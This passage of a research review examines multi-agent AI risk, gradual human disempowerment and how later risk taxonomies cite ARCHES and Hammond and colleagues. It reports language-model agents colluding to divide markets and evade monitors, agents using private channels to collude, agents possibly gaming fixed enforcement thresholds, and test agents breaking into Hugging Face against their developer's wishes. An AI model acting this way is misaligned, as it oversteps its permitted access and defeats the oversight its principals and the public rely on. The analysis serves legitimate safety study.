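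That answer works for wealth, which each person can hold separately, but not for problems that can be solved only if nearly everyone takes part. If half of the relevant decision-makers let their AI systems negotiate a treaty against reckless competition and the other half refuse, the competition continues. The objection based on loyal AI is therefore stronger against the claim that all humans would lose everything than against the claim that societies would serve most people badly.

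### Disempowerment or concentration of power

Several critics agreed that something bad could happen, but they disagreed with the paper about what it would be, expecting instead that a small number of people would end up with nearly all the power. One pointed out that companies today mostly benefit their shareholders, even those who barely understand the business. If AI ran the companies, the profits would presumably still go to the owners, who could spend them as they liked. For everyone to lose, something would also have to take the owners' money away, and the critic could not see what that would be.

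The same critic named three features of the present world that make total disempowerment less likely, including that there is no devastating global war and that AI systems have no rights. One of the paper's authors largely agreed about the three features, but could imagine serious disempowerment without any of them failing completely. He expected the barrier to AI rights to weaken first. He also said he was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because he believed it makes an AI takeover more likely, a connection the paper had not developed.

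Duvenaud answers the argument about owners with examples from history. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet most of the new industrial wealth went to other people. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. Both show that legal ownership and high position do not guarantee a share of new wealth. But the people who overtook the aristocrats were also human, so the examples fit a transfer of power between groups of people at least as well as a loss of power by humanity. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not keep collecting some small income forever.

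A small income might be enough to live on. Greenblatt estimated that feeding everyone costs about 1 per cent of the world's economic output today, and would cost a smaller share if AI made the economy much larger. Another participant replied that a comfortable life costs far more than food, and that investors would choose a company that spent nothing on unneeded people over one that supported them. A tax on every company would remove that disadvantage within one country, but only if the government were still willing to impose it, so the dispute returns to the failure of one system to correct another.

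The critic who had written about shareholders asked for a simple story, however crude, in which every step was plausible and power ended up with AI systems whose values no human shared. Duvenaud had offered a sketch in his reply to Greenblatt. A government deploys a slightly superhuman AI system for its own use, and factions argue over whether it should prioritize world peace or national interests. The system receives a muddled mix of instructions and never achieves global cooperation. It ends up promoting the growth of one particular power structure, and most people are left out for good. The sketch shows how a system could follow its instructions and still serve nobody's considered wishes, but it doesn't explain why the people inside that power structure would lose their own influence, which was the step the critic had asked about.

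The 2020 framework's practice of counting stakeholders would have helped here, because "humans lose power" can mean that a billion people lose it to a thousand others or that everyone loses it to machines. Laws against monopolies and coups address the first problem, while limits on what AI may own or decide address the second. Duvenaud doubted that the line was always clear, and asked whether founding a company or a political party to avoid being outcompeted should count as grabbing power.

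### Opposition and conflict

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a different criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He credits both Kasirzadeh's scenario and the one by Kulveit and colleagues with bringing society into a debate that had been mostly about technology. But he argues that their account of society is thin, because in both scenarios technology drives society towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

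Both scenarios rely on feedback loops in which one harm makes another worse, as when automation enriches companies that then lobby for more automation. Jedlička's most specific complaint is that they leave out loops that would slow the process down, such as layoffs that lead to protests and then to laws against further layoffs. He attributes the omission to a theory that treats society as a set of interacting systems, which other sociologists have long criticised for neglecting conflict and people's ability to act.

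Jedlička also stresses that people respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to its actual effects. If customers think a sound bank will fail, their withdrawals can make it fail. Similarly, fear of losing power to AI could provoke strikes, bans or political upheaval long before AI could replace everyone. He uses the term "social singularity" for such a break in social life, caused by the expectation of very advanced AI. His other mechanisms include emotional attachment to AI systems, resentment of pressure to use them, and differences in how quickly countries adopt them. Any of these could speed up, stop or redirect the process.

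Kulveit and colleagues do consider opposition, so the charge that they ignore it is overstated. They ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and they give reasons why the attempt might fail. Their proposed remedies also assume that people can still act. Duvenaud's later account centres on open conflict. He expects large numbers of unemployed people to become full-time activists, and governments to restrict their freedom because no state could function under so much protest.

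Jedlička is right, however, that the paper describes how resistance would fail in much more detail than how it might succeed. His mechanisms add to the range of possible futures, but they don't show which are more likely, and some could make matters worse. Emotional attachment to AI might weaken resistance, and a violent conflict over automation could give a government an excuse to take away people's rights. Duvenaud told Wiblin about a project to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would track how much influence people are losing. Repeated measurements could show whether protests and new laws slow the loss, which neither the paper nor its critics can yet establish.

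## Experiments and incidents sorted by whom the AI agents serve

Critch and Krueger counted stakeholders and AI systems. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues instead distinguish three failure modes: miscoordination among agents with the same objective, conflict among agents whose objectives partly differ, and collusion, in which agents cooperate against people's wishes. They also list seven risk factors, which are conditions that can lead to these failures. The failure modes don't specify how many people, or principals, the agents serve. One way to test whether that number still matters is to take real cases, change the number of principals, and see whether the diagnosis or the remedy changes.

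The table sorts six cases both ways. Hammond and colleagues classified the driving, stock-market and petrol cases themselves. The other three date from 2026, and their labels follow from the same definitions.

| Case | Whom the agents serve | Kind of delegation | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cars and an ambulance | Not specified | single/multi or multi/multi | Miscoordination |
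| Flash crash, 2010 | Many trading firms | multi/multi | None assigned, only risk factors |
| German petrol stations, from 2017 | Competing station owners | multi/multi | Collusion |
| Simulated market, 2026 | Two competing firms | multi/multi | Collusion |
| Simulated workplaces, 2026 | One organisation, or each of its members | single/multi or multi/multi | Collusion |
| Hugging Face incident, 2026 | One developer | single/multi | Collusion |

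### Two cars and an ambulance

Hammond and colleagues simulated an ambulance coming up behind cars on a two-lane road. Two versions of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, drove the cars. One had extra training on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. GPT-4 wrote the training examples, and people checked them. A model that can interpret images described the road to both drivers. Each driver then chose one action, such as moving to the right lane or keeping its speed, without first agreeing on a rule with the other. A simulation counted as a failure if their moves blocked the ambulance.

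The American-trained and Indian-trained models failed in 31 of 40 runs, or 77.5 per cent. Ordinary GPT-3.5 models failed in 2 of 40, or 5 per cent. Forty runs is a small sample, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 62 to 88 per cent for the first group and 1 to 17 per cent for the second.

A more serious weakness of the comparison is that Hammond and colleagues report no runs with two American-trained models or two Indian-trained models. The clash between the rules probably caused most of the failures, but the extra training may also have made each model a worse driver in general, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. GPT-3.5 was an old model when the report came out, and they acknowledge that real cars have complex sensors and steer continuously. They also created the clash by training the models on opposite rules and putting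 them on the same road. The experiment therefore shows that two sensible conventions can be dangerous together, but not how often cars following conflicting conventions would meet.

These cars have no owners, so the kind of delegation is undetermined. It would be single/multi if one taxi company ran both cars, and multi/multi if they had different owners. Hammond and colleagues think agents are most likely to have identical objectives when a single principal deploys them to do a job together. But they think two self-driving cars with different owners also have nearly identical objectives, because both would lose far more in a collision than either could gain by overtaking.

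Both cases are therefore miscoordination, but the remedies differ. One company can retrain its whole fleet to pull over to the same side. Two rival manufacturers have to agree on a common standard, and if they can't, somebody with authority over both has to choose one.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading volume rose to almost eight times its level at the same time the day before, which Hammond and colleagues attribute to high-frequency trading algorithms. They add that, according to later research, the algorithms contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary market imbalances but did not cause it.

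Critch and Krueger use the crash as a warning when they argue for preparing technical tools early. Hammond and colleagues use it to explain feedback loops, in which one program's trades move the price and other programs react with trades that move it again. They list the crash under two risk factors, network effects and destabilising dynamics, but don't assign it a failure mode, perhaps because they reserve failure modes for agents that pursue their objectives competently and discuss harm from agents' incompetence or vulnerability under the risk factors.

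The two texts discuss the same crash but draw different lessons from it. If Hammond and colleagues had taken the example from ARCHES, one might expect their account to include some of its argument about early preparation, but it includes none. They also didn't need ARCHES to find the example, since their co-author Michael Wellman had already studied how trading programs can mislead other traders, and their account cites the official US inquiry into the crash.

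The crash was a case of multi/multi delegation, since many firms each ran their own programs. If one bank had owned them all, a feedback loop could still have formed, because it needs only programs that react to one another. But the bank could have slowed them all down without losing business to competitors. Rival firms cannot easily slow down, because competition pushes each of them to trade faster than its human overseers can follow. They need a higher authority to impose a pause, such as the temporary halt in trading in 2010. Hammond and colleagues suggest similar enforced pauses for other groups of agents that adapt to one another, or a return to earlier strategies when their behaviour passes a set limit.

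### Sellers whose agents keep prices high

German petrol stations began widely adopting price-setting algorithms in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Assad and others, which found that adoption raised margins over the wholesale price by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors, and by 9 per cent across all markets with competition. They take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted their prices to collude. The station owners were the principals, and their algorithms served them well. The motorists who paid more had delegated nothing, so the 2020 framework does not count them. If one company bought both stations in a town, the same algorithms could charge the same prices, but the problem would be a monopoly, and the obvious remedy would be to block the purchase.

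In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied collusion between language models under controlled conditions. Two simulated firms, each run by a language model, sell the same two products. In every round the models decide how much of each product to make, and the price falls as total output rises. Economists call this a Cournot market. In the 2024 experiment that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out to replicate, the price was 100 minus half the total output, so 80 units would sell for 60 each. The models could not talk to each other, but they could see up to 30 rounds of past prices, quantities and profits, and they kept notes on their plans.

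In such a market, firms can keep prices up by dividing the products between them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product. They compared both figures with a competitive baseline in which each firm responds to the other in the most profitable way, because a firm that can make one product more cheaply has reason to make more of it even without colluding. They then graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion).

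They tested three sets of rules, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the models simply pursued profit. In the second, their instructions also banned collusion and market division. In the third, a separate program monitored the public market data and punished suspicious patterns with warnings, then fines, then suspension. Fines began at 35 per cent of a round's profit and could rise to 100 per cent.

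| Rules | Severe collusion (grade 4) | Strong or severe collusion (grade 3 or 4) | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 71.1% | 3.10 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 68.9% | 3.02 |
| Enforced penalties | 5.6% | 24.4% | 1.82 |

The written ban did not reliably improve behavior. When GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, the average grade even rose under the ban, from 2.93 to 3.60. Penalties work on a different principle, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write as *pS* ≥ Δπ, where *p* is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty, *S* is the expected cost of that penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion in each round. If collusion earns a firm an extra 500 a round and the chance of a penalty is one in four, the penalty has to cost at least 2,000 to stop a firm that cares only about money.

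The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests, because the enforcement program monitored the same two measures used for grading. A model could learn to keep those figures low and still restrict output, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might game fixed thresholds. Average total profit fell from about 79,800 with no rules to 66,800 with penalties, but the second figure is after fines, so the drop does not prove that buyers paid less. The program also had to step in during 81 of the 90 runs, so the threat of punishment alone was rarely enough.

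This is one-to-one multi/multi delegation, as in the delegation games of Sourbut, Hammond and Wood. The written ban adds a single/single problem, because a model that divides the market anyway is disobeying its own firm. The firm profits from this disobedience, so it has little reason to correct it unless it faces an outside penalty. If one company owned both firms, it could openly assign each product to a different factory. That would be an ordinary business plan with the same figures, and buyers would be no better off.

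The number of developers mattered much less than the number of owners. Three of the six pairings put models from different developers against each other. With no rules, their average grade was 3.22, compared with 2.98 for pairs of the same model. The 2024 language-model agenda had suggested that agents with a common origin might cooperate more easily, but there was no sign of this in these six pairings.

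### Agents that work against their own principal

In one simulated workplace in *Colosseum*, each agent acts for a software engineer and claims one task. The team scores well if the agents complete many important tasks, match tasks to skills and avoid claiming the same one twice. The researchers gave two of the agents a private channel but did not describe it as special or suggest that the agents collude.

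To measure the effect on what the agents said, the researchers had a language model grade the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. They also measured the effect on what the agents did by calculating how far each agent fell short of the best result it could have had, given everyone else's choices. If the two agents with the channel fell short by 2 points on average and the rest by 5, the pair had an advantage of 3.

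Across nineteen models, with ten matched trials of each, the private channel raised the grade for collusive talk by an average of 0.51 (95 per cent interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage rose by 0.31 (−0.52 to 1.19), so there may have been no real gain. Eleven of the nineteen models showed some gain, which is close to what chance would produce. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint score, fifteen models showed a gain.

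The researchers then ran fifty trials of one model, GPT-4.1 mini, and found a gain of 2.18, with an interval of 0.07 to 4.30. They had picked this model because it had already shown a large effect, so they call the result exploratory. They also could not fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having another place to talk. There is therefore fairly good evidence that a private channel encourages collusive talk, but only weak evidence that it leads to collusive action when nobody has asked for it.

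Whether this is collusion depends on who the principal is. The researchers treat the team's score as the intended goal, which makes the organisation the principal and the delegation single/multi. But each agent also acts for an engineer. If the engineers are the principals, an agent that wins a suitable task for its engineer is doing its job, and two agents that help each other are bargaining. Critch and Krueger left open when an institution is united enough to count as one stakeholder, and the answer here also affects the remedy. If the organisation is the principal, it could audit the private channel, which significantly reduced collusion in a further test. If the engineers have legitimate claims of their own, they need a fair way to share out the work.

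Another simulation shows that counting agents can miss large differences in what they control. In a simulated group of hospitals, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved their hidden aims more reliably than coalitions made up only of departments from one hospital.

The principal is much clearer in the July 2026 incident, in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. *Colosseum* cites the incident as an example of agents coordinating on an objective other than the one they were given.

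Hammond and colleagues allow for this kind of collusion, in which agents have compatible interests but their cooperation is unwanted. It can occur without rivalry between principals. In ARCHES it belongs under single/multi control, where Critch and Krueger described problems but proposed no research. It also makes their rule for counting systems harder to apply. The rule relies on limited communication between systems, so agents that start to coordinate are less obviously separate.

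Because one company was the only principal, it had the authority to stop every agent, though that authority helps only if the company notices in time what its agents are doing. If the agents had belonged to ten developers, their behavior would still count as collusion, but each developer could have stopped only its own agents and would have had to rely on the other nine to stop the rest.

### What the number of principals changes

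The number of principals affects the remedy in all six cases, because a single owner can act alone but several owners need a standard, an agreement or a regulator. Hammond and colleagues did not base their classification on the number of principals, but they take it into account when discussing how to encourage cooperation. They warn against relying on methods that require every agent to use the same learning algorithm, or that change the agents' objectives, when independent companies develop the agents for their own purposes.

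The diagnosis depends less often on whom the agents serve. Two cars that block an ambulance have miscoordinated, whoever owns them. But that older question does separate two kinds of collusion. The petrol stations' algorithms enriched the stations' owners at the expense of outsiders, so the owners had no reason to stop them. OpenAI's agents acted against their own developer's wishes, so OpenAI had a strong reason to stop them. Fines suit the petrol stations because they give the owners a reason to stop. A developer in OpenAI's position already wants to stop the collusion and mainly needs better ways to monitor and contain its agents. Hammond and colleagues discuss both kinds under one heading.

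None of the six cases illustrates conflict, but whether a failure counts as conflict can depend on how many principals the agents serve. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which language-model agents shared resources such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapse in only 54 per cent of runs. If every boat worked for one owner who wanted the largest sustainable catch, the agents would have the same objective. Any remaining overfishing would then count as miscoordination rather than conflict, and the owner could prevent much of it by giving each boat a quota.

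Counting principals has its own limits. The "multi" category includes markets with two petrol stations and markets with two hundred, but the rise in margins was about three times as large in markets with two competitors as in competitive markets generally. The count also leaves out the motorists, whereas Hammond and colleagues include such people when they describe collusion as cooperation that harms others. To choose a remedy, a regulator would need to know who owns the algorithms and who pays more because of them.

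None of these cases tests gradual disempowerment, which concerns whole societies over years. The flash crash was over within minutes, and the simulations contain no voters, families or governments that could lose influence. The petrol study used data from a real market, but it measured only margins in one industry. Motorists paid more for fuel but kept their jobs and their votes, and the state still depended on both.

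## How risk classifications of 2025 and 2026 use the two reports

Recent classifications of AI risk take the idea of multi-agent risk from Hammond and colleagues, and one of them also takes a path to catastrophe from Kulveit and colleagues. But they don't count the humans involved, and they rarely record whether one company owns all the agents in a group. This matters because a company that owns every agent can stop them all, while one that owns only some needs help from the other owners. The word "delegation" also reappears in a Google DeepMind paper, which takes it from other sources.

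### Polarity

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes six risks along seven dimensions. Chin codes one of them, gradual loss of control, in both the text and a summary table, and the two versions differ on two dimensions.

| Dimension | What it asks | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone mean to cause the harm? | Unintentional |
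| Competency | Does the AI succeed at something unwanted, or fail at something wanted? | Variable in the text, competent in the summary |
| Entity | Does the risk come from humans, AI or both? | Variable |
| Polarity | Does it come from one agent or from interactions among several? | Multi-agent |
| Linearity | Is there a simple chain of causes, or are there feedback loops and cascades? | Non-linear |
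| Reach | Does the harm stay with those involved, or spill over to others? | Internalised |
| Order | Is it a direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect? | Variable in the text, first-order in the summary |

Chin classifies risks by polarity, as single-agent or multi-agent, citing Hammond and colleagues and a 2019 report by Eric Drexler. A risk is multi-agent if it arises from interactions among several parties and the harm can't be traced to a single agent. Because the definition requires both, a risk can involve many agents and still count as single-agent. For example, Chin codes cyberattacks as single-agent while citing an experiment in which teams of language-model agents exploited security flaws. This is probably because one attacker can direct a whole team, so the harm still has a single source.

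Polarity depends on the number of AI systems, not the number of humans. Chin's geopolitical risk is a race between rival countries, so it always involves several human parties, yet its polarity is "variable". The flat owners who share one heating system in the ARCHES scheme would be classed as single-agent, as would a student using a chatbot. A warehouse firm's robots and the cars of rival manufacturers would both be classed as multi-agent, although only the manufacturers would need to agree on a remedy.

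None of the other dimensions records how many humans and AI systems are involved. The Entity dimension records whether humans or AI systems are the source of a risk, but not how many there are or whom the systems serve. Unlike ARCHES, the Reach dimension covers people who have delegated nothing, such as the German motorists who paid more for petrol.

### Gradual loss of control

Citing Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, Chin defines gradual loss of control as a buildup of smaller disruptions that weakens society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. But Chin takes the step-by-step pathway from Kulveit and colleagues, and that pathway has no critical event. In it, capable AI comes into wide use and displaces people from their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. Chin has combined two scenarios that end differently, one in a breakdown and the other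 in an economy that may still be running efficiently.

The pathway also keeps only the economic part of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which affects the remedy. Because capable AI is mostly desirable, Chin expects most of the protection to come late in the chain, from managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. A guaranteed income would break the chain by letting people pay for food. It would not help people who have an income but no influence, whom Kulveit and colleagues also worry about, and it might depend on the goodwill of a state that no longer needs the people it supports.

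The inconsistent coding of effects as first-order or second-order matters for the same reason. Chin's example of a second-order effect is political instability that follows mass unemployment. The summary's "first-order" label therefore fits the shortened pathway, but much of the original argument is about how job losses would affect politics and culture, which are effects of the kind Chin calls second-order.

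*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey, splits the scenario up further. More than 100 experts guided the report, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so widely for decisions and other important functions that human control weakens. The report gives the active kind its own section but the passive kind a footnote, which refers readers to a section on human autonomy for a partial discussion of similar scenarios.

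That section is mainly about individuals. It covers people who accept automated advice too readily, people who spend time with AI companions, and chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. A separate section covers the labour market. Bengio and colleagues consider whether harm to individuals could accumulate across economic, political and social systems until it crosses a threshold, but they call this "highly speculative" and note that researchers lack methods to detect it. Their discussion of accumulation and thresholds is closer to Kasirzadeh than to Kulveit and colleagues.

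Autonomy in this sense differs from influence. A well-informed voter who never uses a chatbot may have excellent judgement and still lose bargaining power when her employer and her government stop needing her. Tests of whether people rely too much on AI would not detect her loss. Someone else could rely heavily on an AI adviser and remain powerful because he owns the company that runs it.

The survey probably gives the scenario little space because Bengio and colleagues set out to synthesise scientific evidence, and there is very little evidence about whole societies losing influence. The writing group knew of the scenario, since its members included Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, as well as Kasirzadeh.

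### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues' three failure modes appear more fully in some risk classifications than in others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats all three by name and credits their report. It adds that addressing compounding failures across many agents will require measures that no single party can carry out alone. This is true of multi/multi delegation, but a single owner of all the agents could often act alone.

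Bengio and colleagues also mention coordination failures, conflict and collusion. They treat the first two as reliability problems, and their example of a multi-agent system is a lead agent that divides a literature review among several subagents. An error by one agent can spread to the others, and agents built on the same model may fail together. Collusion appears later, as a concern that some researchers have raised without much evidence.

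Bengio and colleagues published this in February 2026, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident is strong evidence that agents can coordinate in ways their developer does not want. It happened during testing, so it is weaker evidence of how often agents collude in ordinary use.

The benchmark review *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* makes multi-agent risk one of ten categories. It states that Hammond and colleagues identify seven risk factors but doesn't list them. Its own examples, which don't include conflict, are collusion, cascading failures, information leaks between agents, harmful behaviour that nobody designed, and coordination failures.

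The two remaining failure modes have changed meaning. The benchmark review describes coordination failures as agents working "at cross-purposes", which, unlike miscoordination in the Hammond report, could also cover agents with different objectives and so may include some cases of conflict. The difference is important for test designers. Two delivery robots that block a doorway because each expects the other to move need a common rule. But if they serve rival shops and each wants to go first, a rule will help only if both have a reason to obey it.

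The benchmark review uses a narrower meaning of collusion, in which agents coordinate to get around safety constraints that apply to each of them individually. That meaning fits agents that defy their own developer, but it fits the petrol stations badly, because their algorithms could keep prices high without evading any safety constraint.

The review's main experiment also left out this category. The researchers ran twelve models on four benchmarks, all from other categories (harmful requests, malicious instructions hidden in data, and misaligned goals), and compared the rankings. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives no evidence that the benchmarks rank models consistently. It is still unknown whether tests of multi-agent safety agree with one another any better.

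### Delegation as a design problem

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose rules for handing over tasks when AI agents hire one another. Delegation, as they use the term, transfers authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. Either party may be a human or an AI system, so they also discuss AI systems that delegate to people, such as ride-hailing software that assigns work to drivers. The ARCHES classification does not cover this case, because in ARCHES only humans delegate.

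Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant to organise a conference. The assistant hires a venue agent, which hires a catering agent. Tomašev and colleagues would make each agent responsible for the one it hired. The venue agent checks the catering and sends a signed report to the assistant. The assistant then has to judge only whether the venue agent is competent to check the catering. Each agent also passes on only the access that the smaller task requires, so the catering agent might see the number of guests but not the woman's email. At set points in a long chain, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the woman for new authority.

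In ARCHES this is single/multi delegation, with one stakeholder and three AI systems. It would still be single/multi if the assistant had hired the caterer directly, or if the woman had instructed all three agents herself, but these arrangements differ in who can inspect whom and who bears the consequences of a mistake. Counting stakeholders and AI systems doesn't capture these differences, which are the main subject of the DeepMind paper.

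Tomašev and colleagues trace their idea of delegation to Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone's 1998 theory of how software agents delegate. They add the principal-agent problem from economics, in which someone hired to do a task has motives of their own. They take the span of control, the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively, from research on organisations. They also discuss a 1980 protocol in which one program announces a task and others bid for it. All of these ideas are much older than ARCHES, which their long reference list does not include.

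Even so, the proposals by Tomašev and colleagues for monitoring, clear specifications and revocable permissions correspond roughly to comprehension, instruction and control in ARCHES. But Critch and Krueger explained those abilities through a chief executive and her employee, and the later paper also starts from human workplaces, so the two groups could probably have reached similar requirements independently. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that people who delegate routine work may lose the skill to judge the results. This resembles enfeeblement in ARCHES, but they connect it to a 1983 article by Lisanne Bainbridge on the ironies of automation. They propose giving people some tasks that an AI system could do more efficiently, to keep them in practice.

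The DeepMind paper takes up how one stakeholder can control many systems, a problem for which ARCHES gave no research directions. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many agents a person can oversee before fatigue causes too many errors. They also propose automatic circuit breakers that cancel permissions along a whole chain when an agent's reputation suddenly drops. As in Critch and Krueger's hospital example, stopping every agent at once could do more damage than the original fault. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest backup agents and saved records of partial work, which would reduce that danger. They report no experiments with this design.

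They cite Hammond and colleagues for systemic risks and for collusion, which they describe as fixing prices, blacklisting competitors and manipulating markets. The benchmark review made nearly the opposite selection, keeping the collusion that evades safety constraints rather than the collusion that can enrich the agents' owners.

A second recent use of "delegation" is narrower. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) analyzes when one principal, uncertain about an AI system, should let it decide on her behalf. This is single/single delegation, and the analysis doesn't depend on the other three kinds or on the claim that one kind soon turns into another.

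### Direct and second-hand citation

Neither Chin nor Tomašev and colleagues cite ARCHES, but both cite Hammond and colleagues, who do. Chin also cites Kulveit and colleagues, who cite ARCHES too. The benchmark review credits only Hammond and colleagues in its account of multi-agent risk. Bengio and colleagues cite their sources by number, and their discussions of interacting agents and autonomy don't use the four kinds of delegation or any other distinctive term from ARCHES.

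The two 2025 reports cite ARCHES for the points that aligned agents can conflict and that the side effects of many interacting systems deserve study. They do not cite it for the classification or the multiplicity thesis, so someone who knew ARCHES only through these citations would not learn about either.

Chin lists the six types of risk from the 2023 taxonomy by Critch and Russell, which probably derives from ARCHES but does not cite it. A search for citations would therefore miss this connection. The connection is unrelated to the number of humans and AI systems.

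Chin and ARCHES both discuss the flash crash of 2010 and the Montreal Protocol, but this is weak evidence that ARCHES influenced Chin, because two writers on technological risk can easily choose the same famous events. They also use the examples for different purposes. Chin uses the crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control and the treaty as a response to environmental harm, and cites the official inquiry into the crash and the original research on ozone.

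These few works show what some writers mean by "multi-agent", "collusion" and "delegation", but not how common each meaning is. Finding that out would require reading each use in context across a defined body of literature, such as every paper that cites either 2025 report. Counting the word "delegation" would not be enough, because it appears very often in the DeepMind paper, which doesn't use the ARCHES classification.
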